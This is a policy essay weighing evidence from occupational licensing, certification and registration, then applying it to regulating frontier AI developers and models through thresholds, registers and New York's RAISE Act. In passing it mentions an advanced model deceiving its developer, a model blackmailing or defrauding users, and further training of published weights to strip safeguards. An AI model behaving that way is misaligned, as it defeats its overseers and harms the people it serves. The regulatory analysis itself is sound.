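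A licence can also prevent more harm in occupations where harm is severe and frequent. A poor midwife could kill a patient, which is far worse than the bad paint job a customer usually gets from a poor house painter.

The midwifery laws differ from the other cases in all of these ways, so nobody can tell from this evidence which difference mattered most. The results suggest that a basic requirement tied closely to the cause of harm can work well, and that adding to an existing requirement often achieves little.

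Rules that improve quality may also reduce access. Anderson and colleagues cite a study which found that state regulations raised the quality of child care but reduced the number of child care centres. Such rules benefit children who attend the better centres but may harm those whose families can no longer find a place.

### Boards run by members of the trade

Friedman predicted that trades would seek control over their own licensing and use it to keep newcomers out. The history of the 150-hour rule partly fits. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's association, proposed the requirement for its members, and 84% of those who voted backed it in 1988. Most state accountancy boards adopted it as law only after that vote. The voters already had their credentials, and later candidates had to pay for the extra year.

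But accountants had another reason to act, because several companies had failed in the 1980s soon after auditors approved their accounts, and Congress was considering new federal regulation. Barrios describes the 150-hour rule as part of the profession's attempt to show that it could regulate itself. If the rule was meant to raise every licence holder's earnings, Le and Shah's findings suggest that it failed for the newcomers who had to take more accounting courses.

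In some states, midwives had to pass an exam set by the board of medical examiners, which was controlled by doctors, a rival profession. Doctors also led the campaign against midwives, and many called for a complete ban. Studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than mothers attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist. Yet the licensing laws that resulted saved lives, so a self-interested campaign for a licence does not prove that the licence is harmful.

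Antitrust authorities have become concerned about licensing boards run by members of the trade they regulate. Farronato and colleagues cite a case between the US Federal Trade Commission and North Carolina's board of dental examiners. The studies above show that professions have pushed for rules that reduce entry. None of them compares these boards with boards run by outsiders, so they don't show how much a more independent board would change.

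### The best case for licensing

Defenders of licensing can fairly argue that economists have mostly studied the wrong occupations. To measure the effect of a licence, researchers need to compare places that require it with places that don't. Every American state requires a licence to practise medicine, so researchers can't make that comparison for doctors, for whom the case for licensing may be strongest.

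Kleiner and Soltas found some support for this view. The more states licensed an occupation, the more a licence increased what consumers were willing to pay. Extrapolating beyond their data to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated an increase of 50%, enough for licensing to be worthwhile there. But every state also licenses barbers, so universal licensing does not prove that an occupation is dangerous.

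Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Law and Kim, which found that states with stricter licensing rules for doctors in the early twentieth century had fewer deaths from appendicitis and childbirth. The childbirth result rests on only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, so other differences between the states might explain it.

Defenders of licensing can also argue that if the basic licence already works, we should expect studies to find no benefit from a stricter one. This is a reasonable defence of the basic licence, but it gives a state no reason to add further requirements.

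### Rare disasters

The most serious gap in this research concerns very rare, severe accidents. Farronato and colleagues warn that their data may be too limited to detect them. They measured customer satisfaction on 122,530 home-improvement jobs. Suppose a serious accident happens on one job in 100,000 under loose rules and half as often under strict ones. That many jobs would then lead to an expected 1.2 accidents under loose rules and 0.6 under strict ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 4.7 million jobs under each set of rules.

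A difference that small can still matter more than the price increase. If each accident costs $10 million, halving the risk saves an average of $50 per job. The average price in the study's data was $239, so a 3.2% rise costs the customer less than $8. On these assumptions, strict licensing would be well worth the higher price, but the study would show higher prices and unchanged reviews whether licensing halved the risk or prevented no accidents at all.

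Larger samples don't help if a study measures the wrong thing. Kleiner and Soltas infer the value of licensing from what consumers will pay, and they assume that licensing doesn't affect anyone outside the transaction. They note that this assumption could fail in construction, where a customer may not pay enough for the safety of people walking past the site. Their estimate of a 12% loss therefore leaves out third-party harm, which Friedman considered the main argument for licensing. Barrios's career data have a similar limit, because a promotion record may not show that an auditor missed a fraud.

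Licensing may also shift some harm to work that the data don't cover. If a licence makes electricians more expensive, some homeowners will do their own wiring, and their accidents will not appear in data on hired electricians. Researchers could detect the effect of midwifery laws partly because official figures counted every recorded maternal death, whoever attended the birth, and because these deaths were common.

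## What have registration and certification done in occupations?

Economists know far less about registration and certification than about licensing. Germany made a compulsory qualification voluntary in 53 trades at once, but researchers hardly measured what happened to the quality of the work. The best study of stricter requirements for a certificate is about sellers' badges on eBay. The main studies of registration follow American financial advisers who were registered throughout. They show how much the effects of registration depend on supervision and on who reads the public record, but not what would happen without a register.

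### Germany makes the master's certificate voluntary

Until 2004, anyone running a craft business in Germany generally had to be a *Meister*, or master craftsman. According to *Essays on Labor Market Dynamics* (Lembcke, 2020), an apprentice trained for two or three years, passed a trade test, worked for at least two more years and then took an exam on the craft itself, business, law and teaching. The certificate was valid for only one craft, and opening a firm without it could bring a fine of up to €10,000. Employees didn't need the certificate, so it was a licence to run a business.

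In 2000 a European court ruled that the requirement conflicted with the freedom to provide services across the European Union. On January 1, 2004, Germany dropped the requirement in 53 of its 94 trades. People could still take the exam and use the title, so those trades moved from licensing to certification. Firms in every trade still had to register with the local chamber of crafts.

The government first proposed keeping the requirement only in 29 trades whose work could endanger customers' health or lives. The upper house of parliament objected, and a compromise added 12 more, including bakers, butchers and hairdressers, on the grounds that these trades had invested heavily in training apprentices. The trades that lost the requirement, such as tiling and bookbinding, were therefore ones officials already thought fairly safe, so their experience can't show what would happen if opticians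 or heating fitters no longer needed a licence.

In a chapter written with the economist Christina Gathmann, Lembcke used an annual survey of 1% of the German population to compare the two groups of trades. By 2010 the share of workers who were self-employed had risen by 2.8 percentage points more in the liberalised trades than in the others, which is about 30% of the liberalised trades' earlier share of 9.4%. Most of the newly self-employed worked alone, and the growth tended to be strongest among people who hadn't finished an apprenticeship.

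Part of this increase may be specific to Germany in 2004. Ten countries joined the European Union that year, and for seven years most of their citizens needed a permit to take a job in Germany but could start a business there immediately. In 2007 they owned almost 12% of the new firms in the liberalised trades but only 0.1% of those in the licensed trades. The old rule had been keeping them out, but a country without a similar wave of immigrants might see a smaller rise.

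Researchers disagree about whether firms in the liberalised trades last. Lembcke found that closures fell by about 12% in these trades relative to the licensed ones, perhaps because a retiring owner could now hand the firm to someone without the certificate. However, Haucap and Rasch (2019) stressed in an expert opinion that firms in licensed trades survive longer. For example, the regional trade body Handwerk BW reported in *Betriebsstatistik 2023*, its annual count of firms in the state of Baden-Württemberg, that one in three building cleaners closed, compared with just under 6% of firms in the licensed trades.

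Both accounts can be right. Lembcke's data on closures cover only firms with at least one employee, which leaves out most of the newcomers, and they don't identify building cleaners. Handwerk BW chose a fast-growing trade in which, it says, many people work alone or part-time. A simple comparison of cleaners with electricians, for example, also can't separate the effect of the licence from the other differences between the trades.

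### Pay and training after the reform

Workers already in the liberalised trades had feared that their wages would fall. Lembcke tested this with social security records, matching each employee in a liberalised trade to five similar employees in licensed trades and following them to 2010. Average wages did not fall, and the employees were less likely than their counterparts to leave for another employer or occupation. Other estimates of the effect on employees' wages range from no change to a loss of about 2%. Social security records leave out self-employed owners, whom the licence had protected most directly, but survey data show no clear overall fall in their incomes either.

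Wages for employees who held the master's certificate rose by 3.4% relative to the comparison group in the year of the reform and by 8.8% by 2010. This estimate is less certain than the one for average wages. When Lembcke allowed each occupation its own trend, the gain by 2010 fell to about 6% and could have been due to chance.

It is still plausible that certificate holders gained. Fewer people took the exam once it was voluntary, so masters became scarcer, and some customers would still pay extra for a master. Shapiro's theory also predicts a wider gap between skilled and less skilled workers under certification, because it lets customers who want good work identify it while leaving cheap work available to others.

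Training appears to have suffered. Lembcke found fewer new apprenticeships in the liberalised trades and more apprentices who left early. *Does occupational deregulation affect in-company vocational training?* (Runst and Thomä, 2018) also found a negative effect, though some evaluations of the reform have not. Before 2004 only masters could train apprentices, so requiring tradespeople to qualify as masters also gave the trades more people who could teach. A tiler who works alone has less reason to take on an apprentice than a firm that expects to employ the apprentice afterwards.

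### The missing evidence on quality and prices

In 2019 the research institute ifh Göttingen reviewed the studies of Germany's 2004 reform, the largest switch from licensing to certification that economists have studied, for the German parliament. The studies covered the number of firms, market entry and exit, training, employment and incomes. None measured the effect on prices or the average quality of the work, because both are hard to measure, so the studies could not show whether customers were better off.

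The nearest substitute is a comparison of firms with and without the certificate. Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer (2019), in *Masterful Meisters?*, found that consumers rated firms with the master's title more highly, and concluded that the title was a credible certificate. Customers can therefore use it to look for better work. But masters could be rated more highly whether average quality had risen or fallen since 2004, so the result doesn't show whether the reform did harm.

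Ratings also miss faults that appear late. Haucap and Rasch made this their main argument for compulsory certificates. A warranty would cover a bathroom that starts to leak after three years, but it is worthless if the tiler has gone out of business by then. They thought the master's requirement was a better remedy than reviews because firms in licensed trades survive longer. The argument is sound, but requiring every firm to insure its warranties would deal with the same problem and let uncertified tilers keep working.

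### The licence returns in twelve trades

Germany reversed part of the reform on February 14, 2020. Anyone starting a business in any of 12 liberalised trades, including tiling, parquet laying, interior decorating and organ building, again needed the master's certificate or an accepted equivalent. The minister responsible said this would improve quality. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, criticised the plan as a return to the rules of a guild society and pointed out that Prussia had in effect abolished the requirement in 1845.

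Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger (2021) measured the first effects in *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung*, using the registers of 13 chambers of crafts. New registrations in the 12 trades fell by 70%, from 3,241 in March to August 2019 to 977 in the same months of 2020. The pandemic had begun in between, but in trades that had needed a licence all along, registrations fell by only 7%, from 4,601 to 4,260. With the same 7% fall, the 12 trades would have had about 3,000 registrations, so the pandemic explains little of the drop.

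The lasting effect is probably smaller than 70%, because some firms that would otherwise have opened in 2020 rushed to register before the deadline. The chambers recorded 41% more entries in December 2019 than a year earlier. The figures also include existing firms that moved or changed their legal form.

Later evidence is consistent with this. The Thünen Institute's *The impact of regulation in the German crafts sector, a first look* (2024) reports preliminary results showing significantly fewer new firms in the re-licensed trades and more people passing the master's exam. There are only weak signs so far of more apprentices, so the argument that re-licensing would revive training has little support yet. In the first half of 2024, the number of firms in Baden-Württemberg's licensed trades fell by 685, and Handwerk BW's *Betriebsstatistik zum 30.06.2024* (2024) attributes most of that decline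 to the trades re-licensed in 2020.

The German studies establish that moving from certification to licensing, or the reverse, has a large effect on entry. They don't establish what customers gain or lose when a licence deters 2,000 tilers and decorators, which depends on how well those people would have worked.

The 2020 study also shows a modest use of registration, which let researchers see the new law's effects within months. Official statistics on craft firms for that year were not due until 2022, but every firm had to register with a chamber, and the chambers recorded the exact day.

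### Pay under licensing and certification

Kleiner and Krueger (2013) compared pay across two of the tiers in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, using a national US survey designed for the purpose. They found that 29% of employees had a licence and a further 6% had only a government certificate. Licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages, and certification with a much smaller difference.

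Kleiner and Krueger's result fits Friedman's argument that certificates give a trade less power over prices than licences do. But they compared different people in different jobs, and their certified group was small. Licences may raise pay by keeping people out, but licensed workers may also be more skilled, since a licence may demand more training than a certificate.

Using a larger survey, Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner found that people with a licence earned more than similar people without one and were also more likely to have a job. This is compatible with the 29% fall in employment that Kleiner and Soltas estimated for licensed occupations. People who get a licence can do well while the occupation shrinks, because those who gave up on getting one are working elsewhere or not at all.

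The German masters seem to be a harder exception to explain, since their pay rose when the licence became a certificate. German customers had known their title for generations, an advantage most certificates lack. Lembcke warns that the effects of abolishing a licence may not mirror those of introducing a certificate, since customers may at first be unwilling to pay extra for a credential they have never heard of.

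### Raising the bar on eBay

A certifier has to decide how hard its certificate should be to get. eBay used to give a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with a good record. It then introduced a "Top Rated Seller" badge with stricter requirements, and many sellers lost their status. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) compared hundreds of product categories. The same rule applied to all of them, but far more sellers lost the badge in some categories than in others.

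An earlier version, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2019), found that more new sellers entered where more of the existing ones had lost the badge under the tougher standard. The new sellers were also more extreme in quality. Hui told the American Economic Association that a higher bar attracts more very good sellers and, "somewhat surprisingly", more very bad ones.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten sellers have qualities from 1 to 10, buyers see only whether a seller has the badge, and prices follow the average quality of each group. If the badge requires a quality of 6, sellers with it average 8 and sellers without it average 3. If the requirement rises to 9, the average with the badge rises to 9.5, and the average without it rises to 4.5 because sellers 6, 7 and 8 have joined that group. Sellers 9 and 10 can then charge more, and so can sellers 1 to 5, but the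 price for sellers 6 to 8 falls from 8 to 4.5. Very good and very bad newcomers therefore have more reason to enter than before, and middling ones have less.

Some existing sellers improved their service to keep the badge, and a 2018 draft of the study reports that overall quality rose slightly. But the stricter certificate could not keep out the bad sellers it attracted. If eBay had barred everyone below the new standard, it would have removed those sellers, but also the middling ones whom many buyers were happy to use.

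The certifier must also choose what to measure. In 2016 eBay redesigned the badge again, dropping most buyer reports from the criteria and adding direct measures of what sellers did. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay thought that a good seller could lose the badge because of a courier strike or a misunderstanding with a buyer. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022) explain in *Designing Quality Certificates* that outcomes such as ratings are closer to what buyers care about, but luck affects them, and sellers may try less hard if effort isn't reliably rewarded. They add that a measure such as fast shipping is within the seller's control but covers only part of good service.

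The eBay results are better evidence about certification than anything from the German trades, because they include a measure of quality. But they come from unusually favourable conditions. A marketplace can track a seller's record from one sale to the next, which nobody can do for a plumber. The badge also makes sellers more visible in search results, so it may affect sales even when buyers don't think about what it means. And if a seller without a badge sends faulty goods, the harm falls on the buyer who chose that seller.

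### Investment advisers under two supervisors

American firms that give investment advice register either with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, or with a state. Each firm files details of its business, and the regulator can then inspect the firm. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act moved midsize firms, which managed between $25 million and $100 million, from the SEC to the states. These firms were registered both before and after the move, but their supervisor changed.

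*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared these firms with those that stayed under the SEC. The chance of a client complaint against the firms that left rose by 30–40% relative to its usual level. More of the complaints alleged that advisers had violated their fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first.

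An increase in complaints does not necessarily mean an increase in misconduct. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, pointed out that a change of regulator can also change how much misconduct is detected, or how many unfounded complaints there are. For example, a state office may pay more attention to local investors than a federal agency does.

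That explanation is less likely because complaints rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources and among firms farther from the regulator. If clients were complaining more because help was now nearby, one would expect the opposite. The increase was also larger for advisers with past complaints, more conflicts of interest, and fewer competitors. Charoenwong and colleagues reasonably conclude that weaker oversight led to worse behaviour, though they observe complaints and not the harm itself.

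This is the section's most useful result for a legislature designing a register. Registration gave the states a record of which firms existed and where to find them, but not the staff to inspect those firms. The advisers most likely to misbehave seem to have noticed that the states lacked inspectors.

### Who reads the record?

A register can also work through clients, if they look up advisers' histories and avoid advisers with bad records. The United States publishes these histories on the BrokerCheck website. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used them to build a database of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Although Americans call these advisers "registered", most must pass an exam before dealing with clients, so the rule is closer to a licence, but the study still shows what a public record does once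 it exists.

Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Roughly half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* puts the share rehired within a year at 44%. The firms that hired them paid less and tended to have worse records themselves.

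Egan and colleagues think differences between clients are the explanation. Misconduct was concentrated at firms that serve ordinary retail customers, and in counties with less educated, older and richer residents. Some firms seem to specialise in clients who don't check an adviser's record, while others use a clean record to attract clients who do. The study did not observe whether clients looked up advisers, so this is an inference from where the misconduct happened. The inference fits Farronato and colleagues' finding that a verified licence badge made no detectable difference to whom customers hired for home services.

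If the inference is right, a public record such as BrokerCheck protects the clients who read it but may direct repeat offenders towards those who don't, because the offenders stay in business. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, reported that the researchers wanted regulators to do more to expose disciplinary records and alert consumers to them. Better publicity would help some clients, but to protect those who will never look, the regulator has to read the record and act on it, as the police do with the taxi number in Friedman's example.

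## How far does the evidence from occupations carry over to frontier AI?

The numbers from occupational licensing carry over poorly to frontier AI, but the reasons behind them carry over better. A licence for AI developers is unlikely to cut employment by 29% or raise prices by 3%, because those figures come from trades with thousands of small practitioners. Still, AI companies, like barbers, care more about the rules that govern them than any single customer does, and a regulator without enough staff will miss misconduct in either industry.

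### Who gets hurt, and who can pay

Some of the harm from AI falls on the people who choose to use it. For example, a programmer who trusts a model may ship buggy code. For faults like this, a certificate that buyers understand should work about as well as it does in other markets.

Most calls for licensing are about harms to people who never used the model, such as those from a cyberattack on a power grid or an engineered epidemic. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help someone else cause such a disaster. This is a strong reason not to rely on certification, which leaves a choice between a licence and a register backed by liability.

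That choice depends partly on whether developers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether they could survive a bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, was surprised to conclude that inability to pay seemed to be a smaller problem for the industry than the race for market share and the overconfidence of young firms.

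But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of the harm. A company with $300 billion would pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $3 trillion epidemic. If victims had only an even chance of proving which model the attacker used, the company would expect to pay a twentieth. Liability may therefore be enough for accidents that cost a few billion dollars, at least for the richest developers, but the case for licensing is strong where the harm could be much larger.

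Insurance currently fills little of this gap. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that specialises in them. Such an insurer would have a reason to monitor the developers, but it couldn't cover the largest disasters either.

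### Can anyone judge the quality?

Officials who licensed midwives had a good idea of what was killing mothers and how to prevent it, but nobody has an equally reliable way to stop an advanced AI model from deceiving its developer. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that experts poorly understand the risks of frontier AI, that many safety practices are still new, and that regulators lack expertise and information. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and write more detailed rules as regulators learn.

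The difficulty of judging quality weakens certification and licensing, since both rely on a test. A bad test does more damage under licensing, because it can keep a good product off the market as well as give official approval to a dangerous one. This difficulty therefore moderately favours registration, provided that registered companies must also report what they find.

In some cases, though, the cause of harm is clear. For example, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, suggests requiring developers to prevent the theft of their models. A licence condition like that is more like teaching midwives to wash their hands than making accountants spend an extra year at university, because it addresses a known cause of harm.

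### A handful of firms

The best-documented drawback of occupational licensing is that it keeps people out. At the frontier of AI, the cost of compute already does this. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American companies there at five to ten. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. If applying for a licence cost $10 million, it would add about 0.1% to that spending.

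So the usual objection that licensing restricts entry is much weaker here, as long as the licence applies only to the frontier. But shutting out one of ten AI developers could reduce competition far more than shutting out one of ten thousand plumbers, and the remaining nine would have the money and the motive to influence the regulator.

The small number of firms also makes it harder to find out whether a licence works. Kleiner and Soltas could compare 483 occupations across the American states. Researchers can't make the same comparison with ten developers that sell the same models nationwide, and the worst disasters may be too rare to show whether licensing reduces them.

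### Copies and updates

A state can stop a dentist from working by revoking their licence, but it cannot stop a model from being used in this way once the developer has published its *weights*. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and they are needed to run it. People can copy the weights to any number of computers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they can also train the model further to remove its built-in safeguards.

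The strongest reason to require permission in advance is that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so a fine or a revoked licence comes too late. This reason applies mainly to published weights, since a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still withdraw it. A national licence also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

Models also change faster than dentists do. A dentist's exam result at 25 is some evidence of how they will work at 40, but a developer can make an approved model much more capable within weeks by giving it more time to think, connecting it to other software or training it further. Ansari notes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and a lasting memory.

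That is a strong reason to prefer continuing supervision to any one-off test, including a drug-style approval that ends at release. The closest evidence from occupations is that complaints about American investment advisers rose after the advisers moved from federal to state supervision.

### Matching the tool to the problem

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawmakers often choose a tool without working out whether it would reduce the harm that worries them. They call this "regulatory mismatch". Their main example begins with a 2023 study in which chatbots gave students without scientific training information about potential pandemic pathogens. News of the study encouraged proposals to restrict, register or license large language models.

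Guha and colleagues found broadly similar pointers on Wikipedia. They also argued that an attacker could switch to smaller models that the rules didn't cover, so controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials might be more effective. Their Wikipedia comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023, so it can't show how much today's far more capable models add to the danger. But the argument for controlling laboratories and suppliers still holds, because an attacker needs materials however good the advice is.

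Mismatch is also a familiar problem in occupations, as the accountants' 150-hour rule showed.

The other failure Guha and colleagues describe is a conflict between goals. Checking an AI system for racial bias requires data on race, but privacy rules discourage organisations from collecting it. When the US government ordered its agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. If a legislature told an agency to license only models that are safe, fair, private and accurate, the agency would have to make these trade-offs itself.

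### Company, model or use?

Some people would regulate only how AI is used. Developers could build and release any model, and the rules would apply when someone used it to choose job applicants or approve loans. Agencies that know these fields already have some of the necessary powers. In the United States, the FDA regulates AI in medical devices and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines its use in hiring. Rules on uses can also account for context, since a model that is harmless when it drafts menus may do serious damage when it advises a judge on bail.

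The best objection is that some dangers arise during training, and users can neither detect nor fix them. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a rule for users makes little sense if the worry is that a model will blackmail or defraud them. They also think such rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people have to follow them. They argue that HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, might have required a business to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

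Regulating the model puts the check where the dangerous ability first appears, so one check can protect everyone downstream. It need not burden many firms because, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

However, the danger may not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but not when they work together. A rule about models would also miss a company that let a foreign government steal the algorithm for its next model. And regulators would have to decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as new.

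Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore make the company the main target of regulation. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually stays as safe as it was. Rules for the company can cover its security, its checks on staff and the models it uses internally. They could also require regular reports on any dangerous new capabilities, so nobody would need to define a "new model".

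Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face, but they don't endorse any tier.

One objection is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to escape the rules. Defenders of the rules reply that banking and labour law already treat linked firms as one, and that such splits would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous capabilities that spread to firms far behind the frontier.

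Their argument is convincing for supervision, because so many of the risks depend on what a company does from day to day. It is much less convincing for published weights, because once a model is public, its developer's good procedures no longer protect anyone. A rule about publication therefore has to be based on the model itself. Rules for uses are still the natural way to deal with harms that depend on context, such as unfair hiring.

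### Where to draw the line

Any of these rules needs a threshold, or it will cover students and small businesses as well as the largest developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor requested, suggests choosing the quantity for a threshold by asking when it can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The table compares four candidates.

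| Threshold | When the regulator can apply it | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Data centre operators may be able to verify it | Capability gained by other means, such as more computing while the model answers |
| Revenue | Once the company has sales | Companies already measure it, and it spares small firms | Well-funded developers with few sales, and those that give models away |
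| Research spending | Before or during the year, from budgets | It can cover a developer before it has customers | Developers that reach dangerous capabilities cheaply |
| Tested capability | Mostly after training | It is closest to the actual danger | Dangers that nobody tests for |

Compute thresholds have become less effective as developers have found other ways to improve models. Ansari estimates that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a model that does more computing for each answer. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It is also unclear what to count when, for example, a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or a developer uses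 one model to generate training data for another.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will be well behind the frontier by then.

Revenue is easier to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Elon Musk's company xAI had annualised revenue of only $100 million in December 2024, according to Trout, although it controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 advanced chips. A $500 million threshold would have missed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the small Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such measures can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

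Research spending avoids some of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample rule covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. The rule would cover Anthropic today but probably would not have in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute, according to Epoch AI.

Tested capability measures what people are worried about, but the results come too late for rules about how to train a model, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute because tests can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

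A law that applies only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold misses any developer below either one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead suggests auditing developers that meet any one of several thresholds, which could include one for general capability and others for specific dangers. Requiring only one would cover more developers, so this approach suits light duties such as registration better than a demanding licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers that may need a closer look.

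A fixed threshold is unlikely to last long. The cost of running AI at a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. At the average rate, a task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

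These figures measure the cost of running models, not training them, and benchmark scores are only a rough guide to useful or dangerous abilities. But they suggest that a capability won't stay with a few rich companies for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A spending threshold would still cover the leading developers as their budgets grew, but it would miss the many others who could soon do what the leaders do now.

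Licensing frontier models can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it. The delay is useful if hospitals, power companies and others use it to strengthen their defences. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need frontier models for that work, so licensing that also kept those models from them would waste some of the delay.

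## What does a register of frontier developers and models achieve?

A register lets a government know who is building the most capable AI models and whom to call when something goes wrong. If developers also have to file details of their models, officials can learn about the technology before they write rules for it. But a register does little for safety unless somebody checks the filings and acts on them.

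### What the proposals would collect

In 2023, governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them about the leading models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed requiring developers to register any model above a threshold slightly beyond GPT-4. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The model itself would stay with the company, and only the government would see the filing.

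*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield, a legal scholar, helped write both proposals, so the two are not independent. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would also cover the model's security, whether its weights are public, how the developer monitors it after release, and the results of any safety tests the developer has run. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, because McKernon and colleagues thought methods for testing AI safety were still too immature.

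The proposed register would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or on more than 10^14 tokens (small pieces of text), and any model with more than 10^12 parameters in use at once. For models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the training threshold would be 10^23 operations.

Suppose one developer reports that its new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems. With a register of frontier developers and models, officials could quickly see which other companies have similarly sized models and ask whether they have tested for the same ability. They would also know where to serve legal papers. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes this as making frontier AI "legible" to the state, much as land records once showed rulers who owed tax on which plot.

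All three proposals would also require businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, as American employers have to check that a new worker may legally work. Developers would then need to register to keep their customers, and the government would not have to find every offender itself.

In the 2023 proposal, a developer could lose its registration for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. A truthful developer could count on staying listed, so the scheme is registration. Hadfield's 2026 version has an "off-switch" that would let the government suspend a model's registration if it discovered a serious enough risk. Customers would then have to stop using the model, perhaps because their software checked the register every time it called the model. Since a developer that had filed truthfully could lose the right to sell its model, this registration is a licence by the test used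 for the other rules here, even though the government grants it automatically.

### New York registers companies, not models

New York's register will hold much less. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer files a statement giving its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially. The act does not require the statement to mention any model.

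Information about models reaches the state and the public by other routes. When developers release a frontier model, they must publish a report on their websites covering matters such as its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers in an unreleased model, which the 2023 and 2024 proposals would not cover because they apply only once a model is released.

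A large developer must register to lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This is still registration rather than licensing, because the statute gives officials no power to refuse or cancel a truthful filing.

The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Companies are covered only if they had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a year of fines is less than 0.1% of that revenue for even the smallest. If a large developer fails to "transmit a compliant document", the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. That wording arguably covers the registration statement too, which would make not filing much more expensive.

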